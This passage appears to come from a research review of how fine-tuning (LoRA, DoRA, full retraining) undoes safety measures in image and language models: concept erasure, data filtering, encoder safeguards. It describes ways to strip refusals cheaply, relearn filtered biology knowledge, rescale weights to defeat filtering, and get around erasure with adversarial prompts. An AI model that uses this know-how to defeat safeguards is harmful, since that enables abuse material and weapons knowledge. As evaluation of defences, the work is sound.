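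A more direct test is to train a model without one concept and then fine-tune it on that concept. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) studied a proposal to keep pictures of children out of training data. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, and measured how well filtering prevented models from generating it.

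The filter made many mistakes. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the pictures of children in one test set and wrongly flagged 35% of the other pictures. The researchers estimate that this method left at least 9,800 pictures of children in a training set of 2.3 million images and about 519,000 in one of 34 million.

For each dataset, the researchers trained one model on a filtered version and one on an unfiltered version, then asked people to judge the generated images. Filtering made the stand-in concept harder to produce, but 12 or fewer prompts were still enough for a 95% chance of success. After LoRA training on the missing concept, the filtered model needed one more prompt than the unfiltered model on the smaller dataset and no more on the larger one. On the larger dataset, which contains only pictures with faces, filtering also made playgrounds harder to generate,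 probably because most people in playground pictures are children.

Since the filtered models had still been trained on thousands of examples, LoRA may only have strengthened something they had partly learned. To simulate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues used a different stand-in, a cartoon creature called Sprigatito that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained and so was absent from its training data. Before fine-tuning, no prompt they tried produced the creature. After LoRA training on 200 pictures of it, the model could draw it wearing glasses.

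This experiment also compared adapting the U-Net alone with adapting the text encoder as well. The creature's name contains the Spanish word for "kitten", which might have helped, so the researchers repeated the training with the letters scrambled. With an adapter on the U-Net alone, the model could draw the creature and place it in a forest, but it could not reliably add glasses. When the adapter also covered the text encoder, 85 of 100 images showed the creature with glasses, compared with 87 under the original name. The U-Net could thus learn the new appearance by itself, while training the text encoder helped the model combine an unfamiliar word with a familiar one.

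Creţu and colleagues conclude that concept filtering gives closed models limited protection and open-weight models none. A cartoon creature that resembles a cat is an easy subject, and one author judged the images, so the exact success rates may not carry over to other concepts. But the experiment shows that LoRA can teach a model a concept completely absent from its training data when the concept is a recognisable visual subject and the attacker has pictures of it.

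### Language models that never learned dangerous biology

Filtering has worked better for factual knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological weapons. The stronger filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training set and greatly reduced the model's score on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biology knowledge, without a noticeable loss of unrelated abilities.

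They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject, in two LoRA runs and two full fine-tuning runs. The filtered models resisted the attack for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best earlier methods. The paper averages the four runs, so it doesn't show whether LoRA was more or less effective than full fine-tuning.

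Harmless fine-tuning affects suppressed knowledge differently from missing knowledge. Circuit breaking, one of the earlier methods, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't improve the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology at all. In the filtered image models, by contrast, harmless data could restore what was missing. An unsafe picture can combine common elements, whereas a biological fact is precise and comes from a small number of documents.

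When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it about as well as an unfiltered model, so a search tool could supply what training had left out. Adding circuit breaking helped against supplied passages, but no combination of defences resisted an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker who can find the right passage may not gain much from the model.

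Filtering can limit what a model knows, but it does little to stop an adapter from bringing out general tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. A model needs no specialised facts to be insulting or compliant, so there may be no small set of documents whose removal would prevent this behaviour.

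### Relearning compared with removing refusals

Lermen and colleagues removed refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200, and in TamperBench 64 harmful examples were enough to remove refusals. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier defences added after training generally failed within a few hundred fine-tuning steps. Their attack ran for 10,000 steps but took only about 17 hours on two GPUs. Relearning filtered material therefore takes much more computing time than removing refusals, but it is still feasible.

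Good training data may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 to create the dataset they used and its related datasets and tests, and suggest that an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Examples that remove refusals are easier to produce because they don't have to teach the subject. This difference disappears if someone publishes a suitable dataset, and it is much smaller for images, where a few hundred pictures can be enough to teach a model a new subject.

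Other experiments suggest that relearning can be far quicker. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with up to about 1 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for harmful material. They measured how much medical text a model trained on filtered data needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. They also tested an unlearning method applied after training and their own method, which filters the data and periodically trains the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

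| Method | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

At the larger size, relearning took 20 times as much text after suppression during training as after document filtering alone. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training text. The gap between these figures and the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* is probably due in large part to how relearning was measured. A model can get better at predicting medical text by learning its style and vocabulary, but it needs the facts to answer questions about a subject.

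The same caution applies to a result from Rathi and Radford, who removed individual medical tokens from the training data of a 1.8-billion-parameter model. The model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. These comparisons measure how little the model had learned, not how slowly it relearns. In their fine-tuning attacks, filtering was ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method. Glarou and Jaggi found a much smaller advantage for token filtering over unlearning, perhaps partly because they tuned the attack separately for each model.

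Developers may not have to keep unwanted text out of the training data entirely. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to concentrate unwanted knowledge in one part of a model during training so that the developer can remove that part afterwards. Restoring the knowledge took as many fine-tuning steps as it did after strict filtering. Because the training determines where the knowledge goes, developers know which component holds it, unlike researchers who run ablation studies on finished models.

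#### Does missing information guarantee slow relearning?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that it does not, and give a very small example. Suppose a model outputs ax, where x is either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is x. With a = 0, the output is always zero and contains no information about the answer. The error is

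(a − 1)²/2

and its slope at a = 0 is −1. One training step of size 1 therefore moves a from 0 to 1, and the model is now always right. It contained none of the required information, but it was already in a form that made the task easy to learn.

They then tested the released *Deep Ignorance* models. They rescaled some of the weights in a way that left each model's behaviour unchanged but altered how it responded to training. After 293 training steps on biology questions, the results were:

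| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling removed the filtered model's resistance on the training questions and more than half of it on new ones. The last row shows that rescaling could also make an unfiltered model look resistant. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once an attacker can rescale the weights. That goes somewhat further than their results, since the rescaled filtered model still scored six points lower on new questions, although with three runs per model this gap could be chance. The attack was also short and used test questions, so it may have taught the models more about answering such questions than about biology. Even so,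 the 10,000-step result applies to only one kind of attack, and an attacker who rescales the weights first may need fewer steps.

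## Comparing the parts of an image model: adapters, cross-attention and full retraining

Someone who fine-tunes an erased image model can attach a LoRA adapter, retrain only the cross-attention layers or retrain the whole denoiser. A LoRA adapter can cancel an erasure even though it leaves the existing weights, which contain the erasure, frozen. The adapters that Kim and colleagues trained on harmless images appeared to do this. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes that freezing the weights can help a model keep what it already knows. The studies that compare these options used harmless training data, so they test ordinary use rather than a deliberate attack.

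### Eleven safety methods under three kinds of training

For SPQR, Alam and colleagues applied eleven safety methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then fine-tuned each protected model on about 5,000 captioned photographs of everyday scenes in three separate ways: LoRA, cross-attention training and full retraining of the denoiser. The table's first column of numbers gives each model's harmfulness before fine-tuning, from 0 to 100. The last three columns give the study's robustness score, where a higher number should mean that the safeguard held up better.

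| Safety method | Harmfulness before | LoRA | Cross-attention only | Whole denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 0.2 | 1.000 | 0.869 | 0.726 |
| RECE | 6.2 | 0.980 | 0.942 | 0.980 |
| Scissorhands | 0.4 | 0.960 | 0.712 | 0.477 |
| ESD | 6.4 | 0.950 | 0.657 | 0.684 |
| EraseDiff | 1.2 | 0.942 | 0.692 | 0.726 |
| STEREO | 0.8 | 0.923 | 0.549 | 0.383 |
| UCE | 7.4 | 0.819 | 0.786 | 0.942 |
| MACE | 0.4 | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.657 |
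| SPM | 8.0 | 0.571 | 0.619 | 0.684 |
| FMN | 11.6 | 0.146 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| AdvUnlearn | 10.6 | 0.087 | 0.120 | 0.159 |

LoRA had the highest score for five of the eleven methods and tied for the highest for two more. ESD, for example, scored 0.950 after LoRA and 0.684 after full retraining. For the other four, full retraining scored higher than LoRA. SPM scored 0.684 after full retraining and 0.571 after LoRA, and AdvUnlearn also had its lowest score after LoRA.

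The three kinds of training also differed in length. The LoRA runs made one to three passes through the data, the cross-attention runs three to eight, and the full runs ten to twenty. Shorter training may therefore partly explain LoRA's good results. It is less likely to explain the cases where shorter training did more damage. SPM and AdvUnlearn lost the most safety in the shortest runs, and for seven of the eleven methods, training only the cross-attention layers did more damage than retraining the whole denoiser for longer.

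SPQR is also unclear about which parts the adapters covered. Its main text describes adapters on both the denoiser and the text encoder, but its supplement lists only attention matrices in the denoiser. If the adapters covered the encoder, the LoRA runs changed a component that the other runs did not change. That could matter, since Friedrich and colleagues reduced unsafe output by swapping in a safer encoder.

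#### Adapter rank and other influences

Alam and colleagues also compared LoRA adapters of different ranks. Higher ranks did more damage. At ranks 4, 8 and 16, ESD scored 0.981, 0.942 and 0.867, while SPM scored 0.742, 0.571 and 0.398. The same pattern held for AdvUnlearn and UCE, and for all four methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. Results for LoRA therefore depend on the adapter's rank, and the ranks tested here are all fairly low.

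The location of a safety edit alone doesn't predict how well it survives LoRA. UCE edits only cross-attention weights and scored 0.819 after LoRA. FMN also trains only the cross-attention layers, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, but it scored 0.146. The researchers suggest that LoRA does little harm to safety changes spread across many layers and more to local ones. This doesn't fit all of their results, because they count UCE among the methods with widely distributed safety even though it edits only cross-attention weights.

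The choice of harmless data mattered about as much as the choice of which weights to train. With full retraining, switching the photographs' captions from English to Arabic lowered ESD's score from 0.684 to 0.227 but raised MACE's from 0.657 to 0.979. A developer who tests a safeguard only with English captions could overestimate or underestimate its strength.

### Why the robustness score is hard to interpret

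SPQR defines the score as

R = 1/(1 + eᵈ)

where d is the model's harmfulness after fine-tuning minus its harmfulness before. If nothing changes, d is 0 and R is 0.5. A rise of two points gives about 0.12, and a fall of two points gives about 0.88. Any score above 0.5 should therefore mean that fine-tuning made the model safer.

Alam and colleagues instead describe ESD, SPM, MACE and SalUn as showing a general but less severe loss of safety, although all four scored above 0.5 in every column of the table.

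Ten of the 33 scores in the table are also higher than the formula allows, given each method's starting harmfulness. SalUn began with a harmfulness of 0.2, so it could fall by at most 0.2 points, which would give a score of 0.55. Its reported score of 1.000 would require a fall of more than seven points. MACE began at 0.4 and could score at most 0.60, but all three of its scores are higher. Measuring harmfulness from 0 to 1 would not explain these scores, because the formula could then only give values from 0.27 to 0.73.

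The researchers may have rescaled the score so that 1 means no change, but the paper doesn't mention this. If every published score falls as harm increases, the table still ranks the three kinds of training for each method, but it may not reliably show the size of the differences. Under the stated formula, ESD's gap between 0.950 and 0.684 corresponds to only about two points of harmfulness out of 100, and AdvUnlearn's 0.087, the lowest score in the table, corresponds to a rise of 2.4 points.

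SPQR is weak evidence that LoRA weakens safeguards less than full retraining does, because neither its main text nor its supplement gives the share of harmful images after each kind of training. It also doesn't show how large the difference is. Studies that publish these rates are more useful.

### Harmful rates before and after fine-tuning

*Unstable Unlearning* erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, then fine-tuned the models on other images from the same broad subject. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, it trained the models on pictures of different celebrities. In another test, it erased self-harm, hate, violence and harassment together. The table gives the percentage of test images that showed the erased content. It omits the seventh method, SDD, because using it to erase unsafe content left the model unable to generate usable images.

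| Erasure method | Unsafe content before | Unsafe content after | Celebrities before | Celebrities after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 31.7 | 87.6 | 0.0 | 69.3 |
| Scissorhands | 40.3 | 84.8 | 7.5 | 89.3 |
| ESD | 54.7 | 84.0 | 14.4 | 95.0 |
| SalUn | 84.0 | 87.2 | 36.3 | 93.9 |
| MACE | 27.5 | 31.9 | 4.2 | 39.1 |
| UCE | 64.9 | 67.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

EraseDiff and Scissorhands, which have some of the highest LoRA scores in SPQR, lost most of their protection here. The two studies used different prompts, detectors and training images, so both could be right, but their results show that a high robustness score in one test is weak evidence of how a method will perform in another.

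UCE's small increases came from different starting points. It removed celebrities almost completely, and they stayed removed. But 64.9% of the test images for unsafe content were still unsafe after erasure, so there was much less protection to lose. UCE edits the model's response to particular words, which suits a person's name better than violence, because a prompt can describe violence in many ways.

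#### Different scopes after UCE and ESD

To find out why UCE held up so well, the researchers fine-tuned its erased model in three ways. The erased concept did not return after LoRA, but it returned slightly after full fine-tuning and about as much after training only the cross-attention layers. This fits the view that LoRA is milder, but SPQR scores UCE higher after full fine-tuning (0.942) than after LoRA (0.819). UCE is also a poor test case, because so little of the concept returned after any kind of training that the differences are hard to measure.

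The researchers also varied which weights ESD changed when it erased a celebrity or a fictional character. The cross-attention layers mattered most, and editing all the weights made the erasure only slightly more durable. The result may differ for nudity, since Gandikota and colleagues found that editing the layers outside cross-attention worked best for erasing it.

These comparisons may also not carry over to newer models. UCE and similar methods edit the cross-attention layers in U-Net models, but *Haste Makes Waste?* explains that the equivalent edit in transformer models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 applies to the first layers that process the prompt vectors. An experiment that trains only the cross-attention layers therefore has no exact counterpart in these transformer models.

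#### A theoretical reason for recovery

*Unstable Unlearning* also gives a mathematical argument that recovery depends on the direction of a weight change. In a simplified linear model, let C be the directions that belong to the erased concept and S the directions in which the new images push the weights. The part of the training signal that points back into C is at least

2√(1 − a) × √γ

where a is the share of the original image that remains at a given noise level and γ measures the overlap between S and C. The bound is largest for very noisy images, where a is small.

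The researchers conclude that some recovery is inevitable whenever S and C overlap at all. Their bound supports a weaker claim, because γ measures only the overlap between C and the direction in S that overlaps with it least. If the new images push the weights in several directions and one of these is at right angles to C, γ is zero and the bound doesn't guarantee any recovery. Still, the argument explains how an adapter confined to a few directions can restore a concept if one of them overlaps with C.

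### The same four dog pictures, three training methods

*Erased but Recoverable* has the closest comparison of training methods. Li and colleagues fine-tuned erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 200 steps each time, always on the same four pictures of a dog. Besides LoRA, they used DreamBooth, which normally retrains the whole denoiser, and Custom Diffusion, which normally changes only some of the cross-attention weights.

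They then prompted the models for the erased concept in two ways. The first number in each table cell is the percentage of plain prompts that produced nudity. The second is the percentage under UDA, an attack that searches for wording that gets around the erasure.

| Erasure method | Before | After LoRA | After DreamBooth | After Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44 / 76 | 57 / 87 | 50 / 91 | 34 / 76 |
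| UCE | 28 / 86 | 53 / 90 | 54 / 89 | 58 / 89 |
| FMN | 52 / 94 | 70 / 92 | 83 / 95 | 81 / 95 |
| SPM | 44 / 92 | 52 / 95 | 58 / 94 | 60 / 96 |
| Co-Erasing | 2 / 12 | 25 / 77 | 30 / 77 | 17 / 54 |
| ResAlign | 12 / 38 | 14 / 40 | 14 / 38 | 12 / 40 |
| SHACE | 2 / 14 | 4 / 26 | 6 / 26 | 2 / 32 |

Two of the seven methods, ResAlign and Li and colleagues' own SHACE, were designed to survive fine-tuning. For the other five, the average rate on plain prompts rose from 34% to 51% after LoRA, 55% after DreamBooth and 50% after Custom Diffusion, so LoRA was about as damaging as the other two kinds of fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues had also found only a small difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same ESD model.

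The rates probably overstate nudity, because the researchers counted exposed feet, armpits and bellies. They also don't report how an unerased model behaves after the same training, so the table does not show how close each model came to full recovery. Neither problem should bias the comparison between training methods.

#### Plain prompts can hide the damage

When the erased concept was "gun", LoRA's measured effect differed greatly between the two kinds of prompt. After ESD, the success rate rose only from 2% to 6% on plain prompts, but from 20% to 60% under UDA. Most of the gun results are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 prompts, so the first increase would be about two images and the second about twenty.

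DreamBooth raised ESD's rate to 24% on plain prompts and 51% under UDA. LoRA therefore looks much milder than DreamBooth on plain prompts but slightly worse under UDA. An adapter can apparently leave a model that seems safe in ordinary use but is much easier to attack. Under P4D, another adversarial test, the rate fell from 47% to 28% after LoRA. The paper doesn't explain this drop, so it is safer to conclude only that LoRA made the model more vulnerable to one kind of attack, rather than to adversarial prompts in general.

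SPQR reports a similar contrast. After full retraining, ESD scored 0.684 on the benchmark's main set of unsafe prompts but 0.020 on Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts designed to defeat erasure. Whatever the exact scale, the erasure was far less effective against these adversarial prompts.

### Are particular attention heads responsible?

Li and colleagues suspect that erased concepts return through the attention heads that drift back towards their original outputs. They think fine-tuning preserves and reuses these stable heads, so an erasure stored in them is easily lost. SHACE therefore avoids storing the erasure in those heads.

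To find the stable heads, the researchers fine-tuned the original model on harmless subjects, including a dog, a backpack and a flower, using all three training methods. At several points during training, they recorded the eight strongest directions in each head's output and compared them with the directions before training:

similarity = ‖U₀ᵀU‖²/8

U₀ and U hold the eight directions before and after, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The similarity is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 if they are orthogonal. If six directions stayed the same and two were replaced by directions orthogonal to the original eight, the similarity would be 0.75.

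A head can keep its directions while its output grows or shrinks, so the researchers also measured |log(m/m₀)|, where m₀ and m are the average size of the output before and after fine-tuning. This treats doubling and halving as equally large changes. A head's score is its lowest similarity plus its average similarity, minus penalties for fluctuation and for changes in size. Because the score includes the worst result from any training run, a head stable under LoRA but not under DreamBooth ranks low.

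During erasure, SHACE freezes the weights of the 30 highest-ranked cross-attention heads and trains the rest of the denoiser towards a target similar to ESD's. It also uses generated images of the unwanted concept to make the erasure more thorough.

The finished method largely withstood fine-tuning on harmless data. For guns, LoRA raised the success rate from 0% to 2% on plain prompts and from 10% to 18% under UDA. Results were similar with LoHa, a method related to LoRA that the researchers had not used to choose the heads. Extending DreamBooth from 200 to 600 steps brought the plain-prompt rate to only 8%.

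#### What the ablation shows about the heads

SHACE worked in these tests, but the results don't show that the stable heads are the reason. To check whether they are, Li and colleagues repeated the gun erasure with different sets of protected heads, then fine-tuned each model with DreamBooth.

| Protected heads | Plain prompts, before | Plain prompts, after | UDA, before | UDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
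| None | 0% | 34% | 4% | 44% |
| 30 most stable (SHACE) | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| 30 at random | 2% | 4% | 34% | 42% |
| 30 least stable | 0% | 4% | 28% | 38% |

Protecting heads made a large difference. Without protection, the model had the strongest erasure under UDA before fine-tuning and the weakest afterwards. But on plain prompts it didn't matter which heads the researchers protected. Protecting 30 random heads, or even the 30 least stable, kept the rate at 4%, no worse than the 6% for the most stable heads. The most stable heads weren't clearly better under P4D either, where the rate after fine-tuning was 8% for both the most stable and the random heads, and 10% for the least stable.

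Protecting the most stable heads gave the best result only on UDA, and most of that advantage existed before fine-tuning. The rate started at 10% with the stable heads protected, compared with 34% and 28% for the other two sets. Fine-tuning added 6, 8 and 10 points respectively. With about 50 prompts, those increases differ by only one or two successes. Choosing stable heads seems to have made the initial erasure more thorough, but there is little sign that it made the erasure last longer.

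A simpler explanation is that freezing any 30 heads makes the erasure harder to undo by forcing it into other weights. This would resemble the result for the published "safety layers" of language models, which had no clear advantage over other layers. The ablation can't confirm this, since it tests only one set of random heads and doesn't freeze a similar number of weights outside the attention heads.

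The researchers also added head protection to ordinary ESD. After DreamBooth, the plain-prompt rate for guns was 10% instead of 24%, and the UDA rate was 45% instead of 51%. So protection can help another erasure method, but the researchers didn't test random heads in this experiment, so we can't tell from it whether stability matters.

The ablation also used only DreamBooth, so it doesn't show which heads a LoRA adapter acts through. A more direct test would freeze the stable heads during the later LoRA training and check whether the concept still returned. Another would copy those heads' outputs from the original model into the erased one, much as Lee and colleagues did with whole layers of language models.

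#### Training on the erased concept itself

Li and colleagues acknowledge that SHACE, like other methods that erase concepts by changing a model's weights, offers no general guarantee if the model is later trained directly on the erased concept. They expect recovery to depend on the data, the training method and how long training lasts, but they don't measure it. They fine-tuned on dog pictures, which didn't directly train the model to produce guns or nudity again. Training on explicit images would reinforce any change that brings nudity back, whether in the protected heads, the other denoiser weights or an adapter.

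## Experiments that fine-tune only the text encoder: what happens to erasure and filters

Most erasure methods edit the denoiser, and most tests then fine-tune it, so the new training can overwrite the edit directly. Training an adapter on the text encoder alone leaves the edited weights unchanged. If unsafe images still come back, the cause must be the vectors that the encoder sends to the denoiser.

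According to the main text of *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the LoRA adapters changed only the text encoder, while the safety edit was in the denoiser's cross-attention layers. But according to the supplement, the text encoder was frozen during LoRA fine-tuning. If the supplement is right, the adapters were probably on the denoiser, and the experiment resembles the earlier ones with ESD and UCE. Nothing else in the paper resolves the contradiction, so the results are only tentative evidence about the text encoder.

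### The edits and the later training

The safety edit was UCE, which replaces each cross-attention matrix W that produces keys or values with the matrix W′ that minimises

Σ‖W′c − v‖² + Σ‖W′p − Wp‖²

The first sum covers the vectors c of the concepts to change, each with a new target output v. The second covers the vectors p of the concepts to preserve. To erase nudity, v can be the original matrix's output for a harmless prompt.

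He and colleagues also used UCE to balance the genders of people shown in certain jobs. For factual changes, they used ReFACT, which rewrites some of the text encoder's weights so that, for example, a prompt for the Prince of Wales produces William instead of Charles.

They then fine-tuned the edited models on 1,220 captioned drawings from the Naruto comics, using full fine-tuning, LoRA or DoRA. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that applies a low-rank correction to the direction of the weights and trains their size separately.

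### Unsafe images before and after

To test the safety edit, He and colleagues generated one image for each of 50 unsafe prompts, and people labelled the images. "Unsafe" included violence and blood as well as nudity. The safety checker was on, so the labellers could not judge the images it blacked out.

| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
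| Original | 28 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Edited with UCE | 36 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Edited, then LoRA | 31 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Edited, then full fine-tuning | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Edited, then DoRA | 42 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| LoRA without the edit | 26 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| Full fine-tuning without the edit | 29 | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| DoRA without the edit | 34 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

After LoRA training, the edited model produced 11 unsafe images, about as many as the original model's 10. But the last three rows, which appear only in the paper's supplement, show that LoRA training also raised the count from 10 to 14 in the unedited model, so the edit's failure doesn't explain the whole increase. A fairer measure is how many unsafe images the edit prevented. It prevented 8 before fine-tuning, 3 after LoRA, 1 after DoRA and none after full fine-tuning.

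The blocked images complicate this comparison because some of them were probably unsafe. If all seven blocked images from the edited model were unsafe, it produced nine unsafe images in total. That is more than the eight after full fine-tuning or the five after DoRA, neither of which had any blocked images. A change in how many images were blocked could therefore explain those two counts, but not LoRA's 11.

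The changes in individual labels suggest the same for DoRA. Only one of the 36 safe images changed its label after DoRA training, so at least four of the five unsafe images must have come from prompts whose earlier image the checker had blocked or the annotators could not classify.

He and colleagues repeated the test on FLUX.1-schnell, a transformer model:

| Version of FLUX | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
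|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37 | 11 | 2 |
| Edited with UCE | 43 | 3 | 4 |
| Edited, then fine-tuned | 40 | 7 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned without the edit | 38 | 9 | 3 |

The edit prevented eight unsafe images before fine-tuning and two after. The paper doesn't state the fine-tuning method used on FLUX or which parts were trained, so this result can't be attributed to the text encoder. The paper also reports that 12 of the 43 safe images changed label, but according to its other figures, at most seven could have.

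### How certain are these results?

With only 50 prompts, sampling error is large. The 95% confidence intervals for the share of unsafe images are roughly 1 to 14% for the edited model, 13 to 35% after LoRA, 8 to 29% after full fine-tuning, and 4 to 21% after DoRA.

Comparing results for the same prompts before and after training is a more sensitive test. After LoRA, ten prompts that had produced safe images produced unsafe ones, and one changed from unsafe to safe. If training had no effect on safety, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. After DoRA, five prompts changed from safe to unsafe and two from unsafe to safe, which could easily be chance. These calculations account for variation between prompts but not between training runs, and the paper reports only one run for each method.

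According to the paper's abstract, DoRA reverses edits most strongly. In the safety test, however, DoRA produced fewer unsafe images than LoRA or full fine-tuning, and more safe images than the edited model did before training. The gap between LoRA's 11 and DoRA's 5 isn't reliable, since a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

The ReFACT edits give more support for DoRA's ranking. With rank-4 adapters, 75 to 76% of these edits still worked after DoRA, compared with 84% after LoRA. At rank 16, the gap was only about two percentage points. The DoRA runs also used an optimiser that keeps raising the learning rate, which may account for some of the difference.

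Another problem is that He and colleagues count any change as damage to the edit, even an improvement. They score gender balance from 0 (equal numbers of men and women) to 1 (all one gender). Their largest "degradation" is for teachers, whose score fell from 0.53 to 0.24 after LoRA, which is closer to balance. The gender edit survived LoRA training. Averaged over six jobs, the edited model scored 0.55 before LoRA and 0.49 after, compared with 0.77 for a model with the same LoRA training but no edit.

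They recommend LoRA to users who want to keep an edit. The gender and ReFACT results support this, but it is poor advice for safety edits, since LoRA fine-tuning produced the most unsafe images. They also suggest fine-tuning to remove malicious edits, though backdoors may persist through it.

### How the encoder could get around an edit in the denoiser

If the adapters covered only the text encoder, the denoiser stayed the same, so the new prompt vectors must have caused the change. The most likely explanation, though it is an inference, is that UCE fits its edit to particular prompt vectors and the fine-tuned encoder produces different ones.

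A simplified case shows how this could work. Suppose UCE has to change the output for only one vector, c. The smallest change to W that gives the target v is

W′ = W + (v − Wc)cᵀ/‖c‖²

For another vector x of the same length as c, this adds (v − Wc) × cos θ to the output, where θ is the angle between x and c. The correction applies in full if the encoder still outputs c (cos θ = 1), but only 30% of it applies if the encoder now outputs a vector with cos θ = 0.3. The real method balances many vectors at once, but it also has the most effect on vectors similar to those it was given.

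Moving a vector away from c brings nudity back only if the denoiser still generates nudity from the new vector. Most changes of direction probably remove nudity instead. In the *SafeText* experiments, Hu and colleagues rotated the vectors of unsafe prompts, which removed 99.3% of the nude body parts from the images. Changing only the vectors' length, by an equally large step, removed 35.7%. The fine-tuned encoder would therefore have to produce vectors in directions that the edit doesn't cover but that still lead the denoiser to generate nudity.

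In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) found input vectors that brought erased objects back without changing any of the erased model's weights. For UCE, these vectors raised the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object from 2.9% to 59.4%, averaged over ten objects, compared with 77.9% for the original model. The denoiser could therefore still generate the erased objects when given the right vector.

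However, Pham and colleagues used pictures of the erased objects to guide their search, while training on Naruto drawings has no such target. Their result shows that the edit can be bypassed, but not that ordinary fine-tuning bypasses it. The gender results also fit this explanation poorly, since the vectors for words like "teacher" evidently changed little enough for that edit to keep working. Perhaps an edit to a few job titles is easier to preserve than one that must cover every way of describing violence or nudity.

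He and colleagues suggest instead that single neurons serve several unrelated concepts, so learning the Naruto style reactivates neurons that also encode nudity. They base this on images from one prompt, saved every 100 steps during DoRA training. The man in the images no longer wore a shirt by step 800, just as the comic style became clear. Kim and colleagues had found that nudity returned before the style appeared, so the timing may vary. Neither explanation has been tested directly. One test would be to measure how far each prompt's vectors moved during fine-tuning and check whether the vectors for prompts that became unsafe had moved furthest from those UCE edited.

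### Why the safety checker blocked fewer images

He et al. interpret the drop in blocked images as a sign that fine-tuning also weakened the safety checker. The checker did not change, so either the images changed or the checker was not running.

The shift to a cartoon style could be the cause, because a drawn body may match the checker's 17 sexual concepts less well than a photographed one. Style could also matter because of three "special care" concepts that Rando and colleagues found in the checker's code. When an image is close to one of these, the checker lowers its thresholds for all 17 sexual concepts, so it blocks more readily. If a drawing no longer resembles a special care concept, the checker would apply its normal, more lenient thresholds.

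This could explain the LoRA results, where four images were blocked with or without the edit, compared with seven or eight before training. It can't fully explain the results for full fine-tuning and DoRA, which both led to ten blocked images without the edit and none with it, although the training drawings were the same.

Perhaps the edit and the training together removed most of the sexual content that sets off the checker, which would fit the high numbers of safe images, 39 and 42. Or the checker may simply have been off for these two sets of images. He and colleagues did switch it off to produce the example pictures in their supplement, but they don't mention doing so for the counts. If they did, the checker would have blocked some of the unsafe images, eight in one set and five in the other. FLUX had no blocked images in any version, probably because it ran without a checker.

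The rise in unsafe images after LoRA is not evidence against the checker either, because some of those images may show violence, which the checker does not block. A fair test would count only images that show nudity, including those the checker blocked.

### Safeguards inside the text encoder

Some developers put the safeguard in the text encoder itself. SafeText starts with the original encoder t and trains a new one, s, to minimise

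average of ‖s(p) − t(p)‖ + 0.2 × average of |cos(s(q), t(q))|

The first average is over 30,000 safe prompts p, and the second is over 30,000 unsafe prompts q. The second average reaches zero when each new vector is at right angles to the old one. The rotation experiment suggests that this should remove nearly all nudity.

Hu and colleagues found that SafeText removed about 99% of the nude body parts NudeNet detected in Stable Diffusion 1.4's images for four sets of ordinary unsafe prompts. It removed at least 98.4% for three kinds of adversarial prompt. ESD removed 80 to 87% for the ordinary prompts and changed the images for safe prompts much more than SafeText did. On five other models, SafeText removed 90 to 99.6% for the ordinary prompts.

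A newer method needs far less data. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, pair 50 prompts that ask for nudity with similar harmless ones. A small classifier learns to tell the two groups' vectors apart, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. The training takes about five seconds. The reasoning behind it is that an unchanged denoiser can only respond to differences that are present in the vectors:

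risk on unsafe prompts ≤ risk on safe prompts + D

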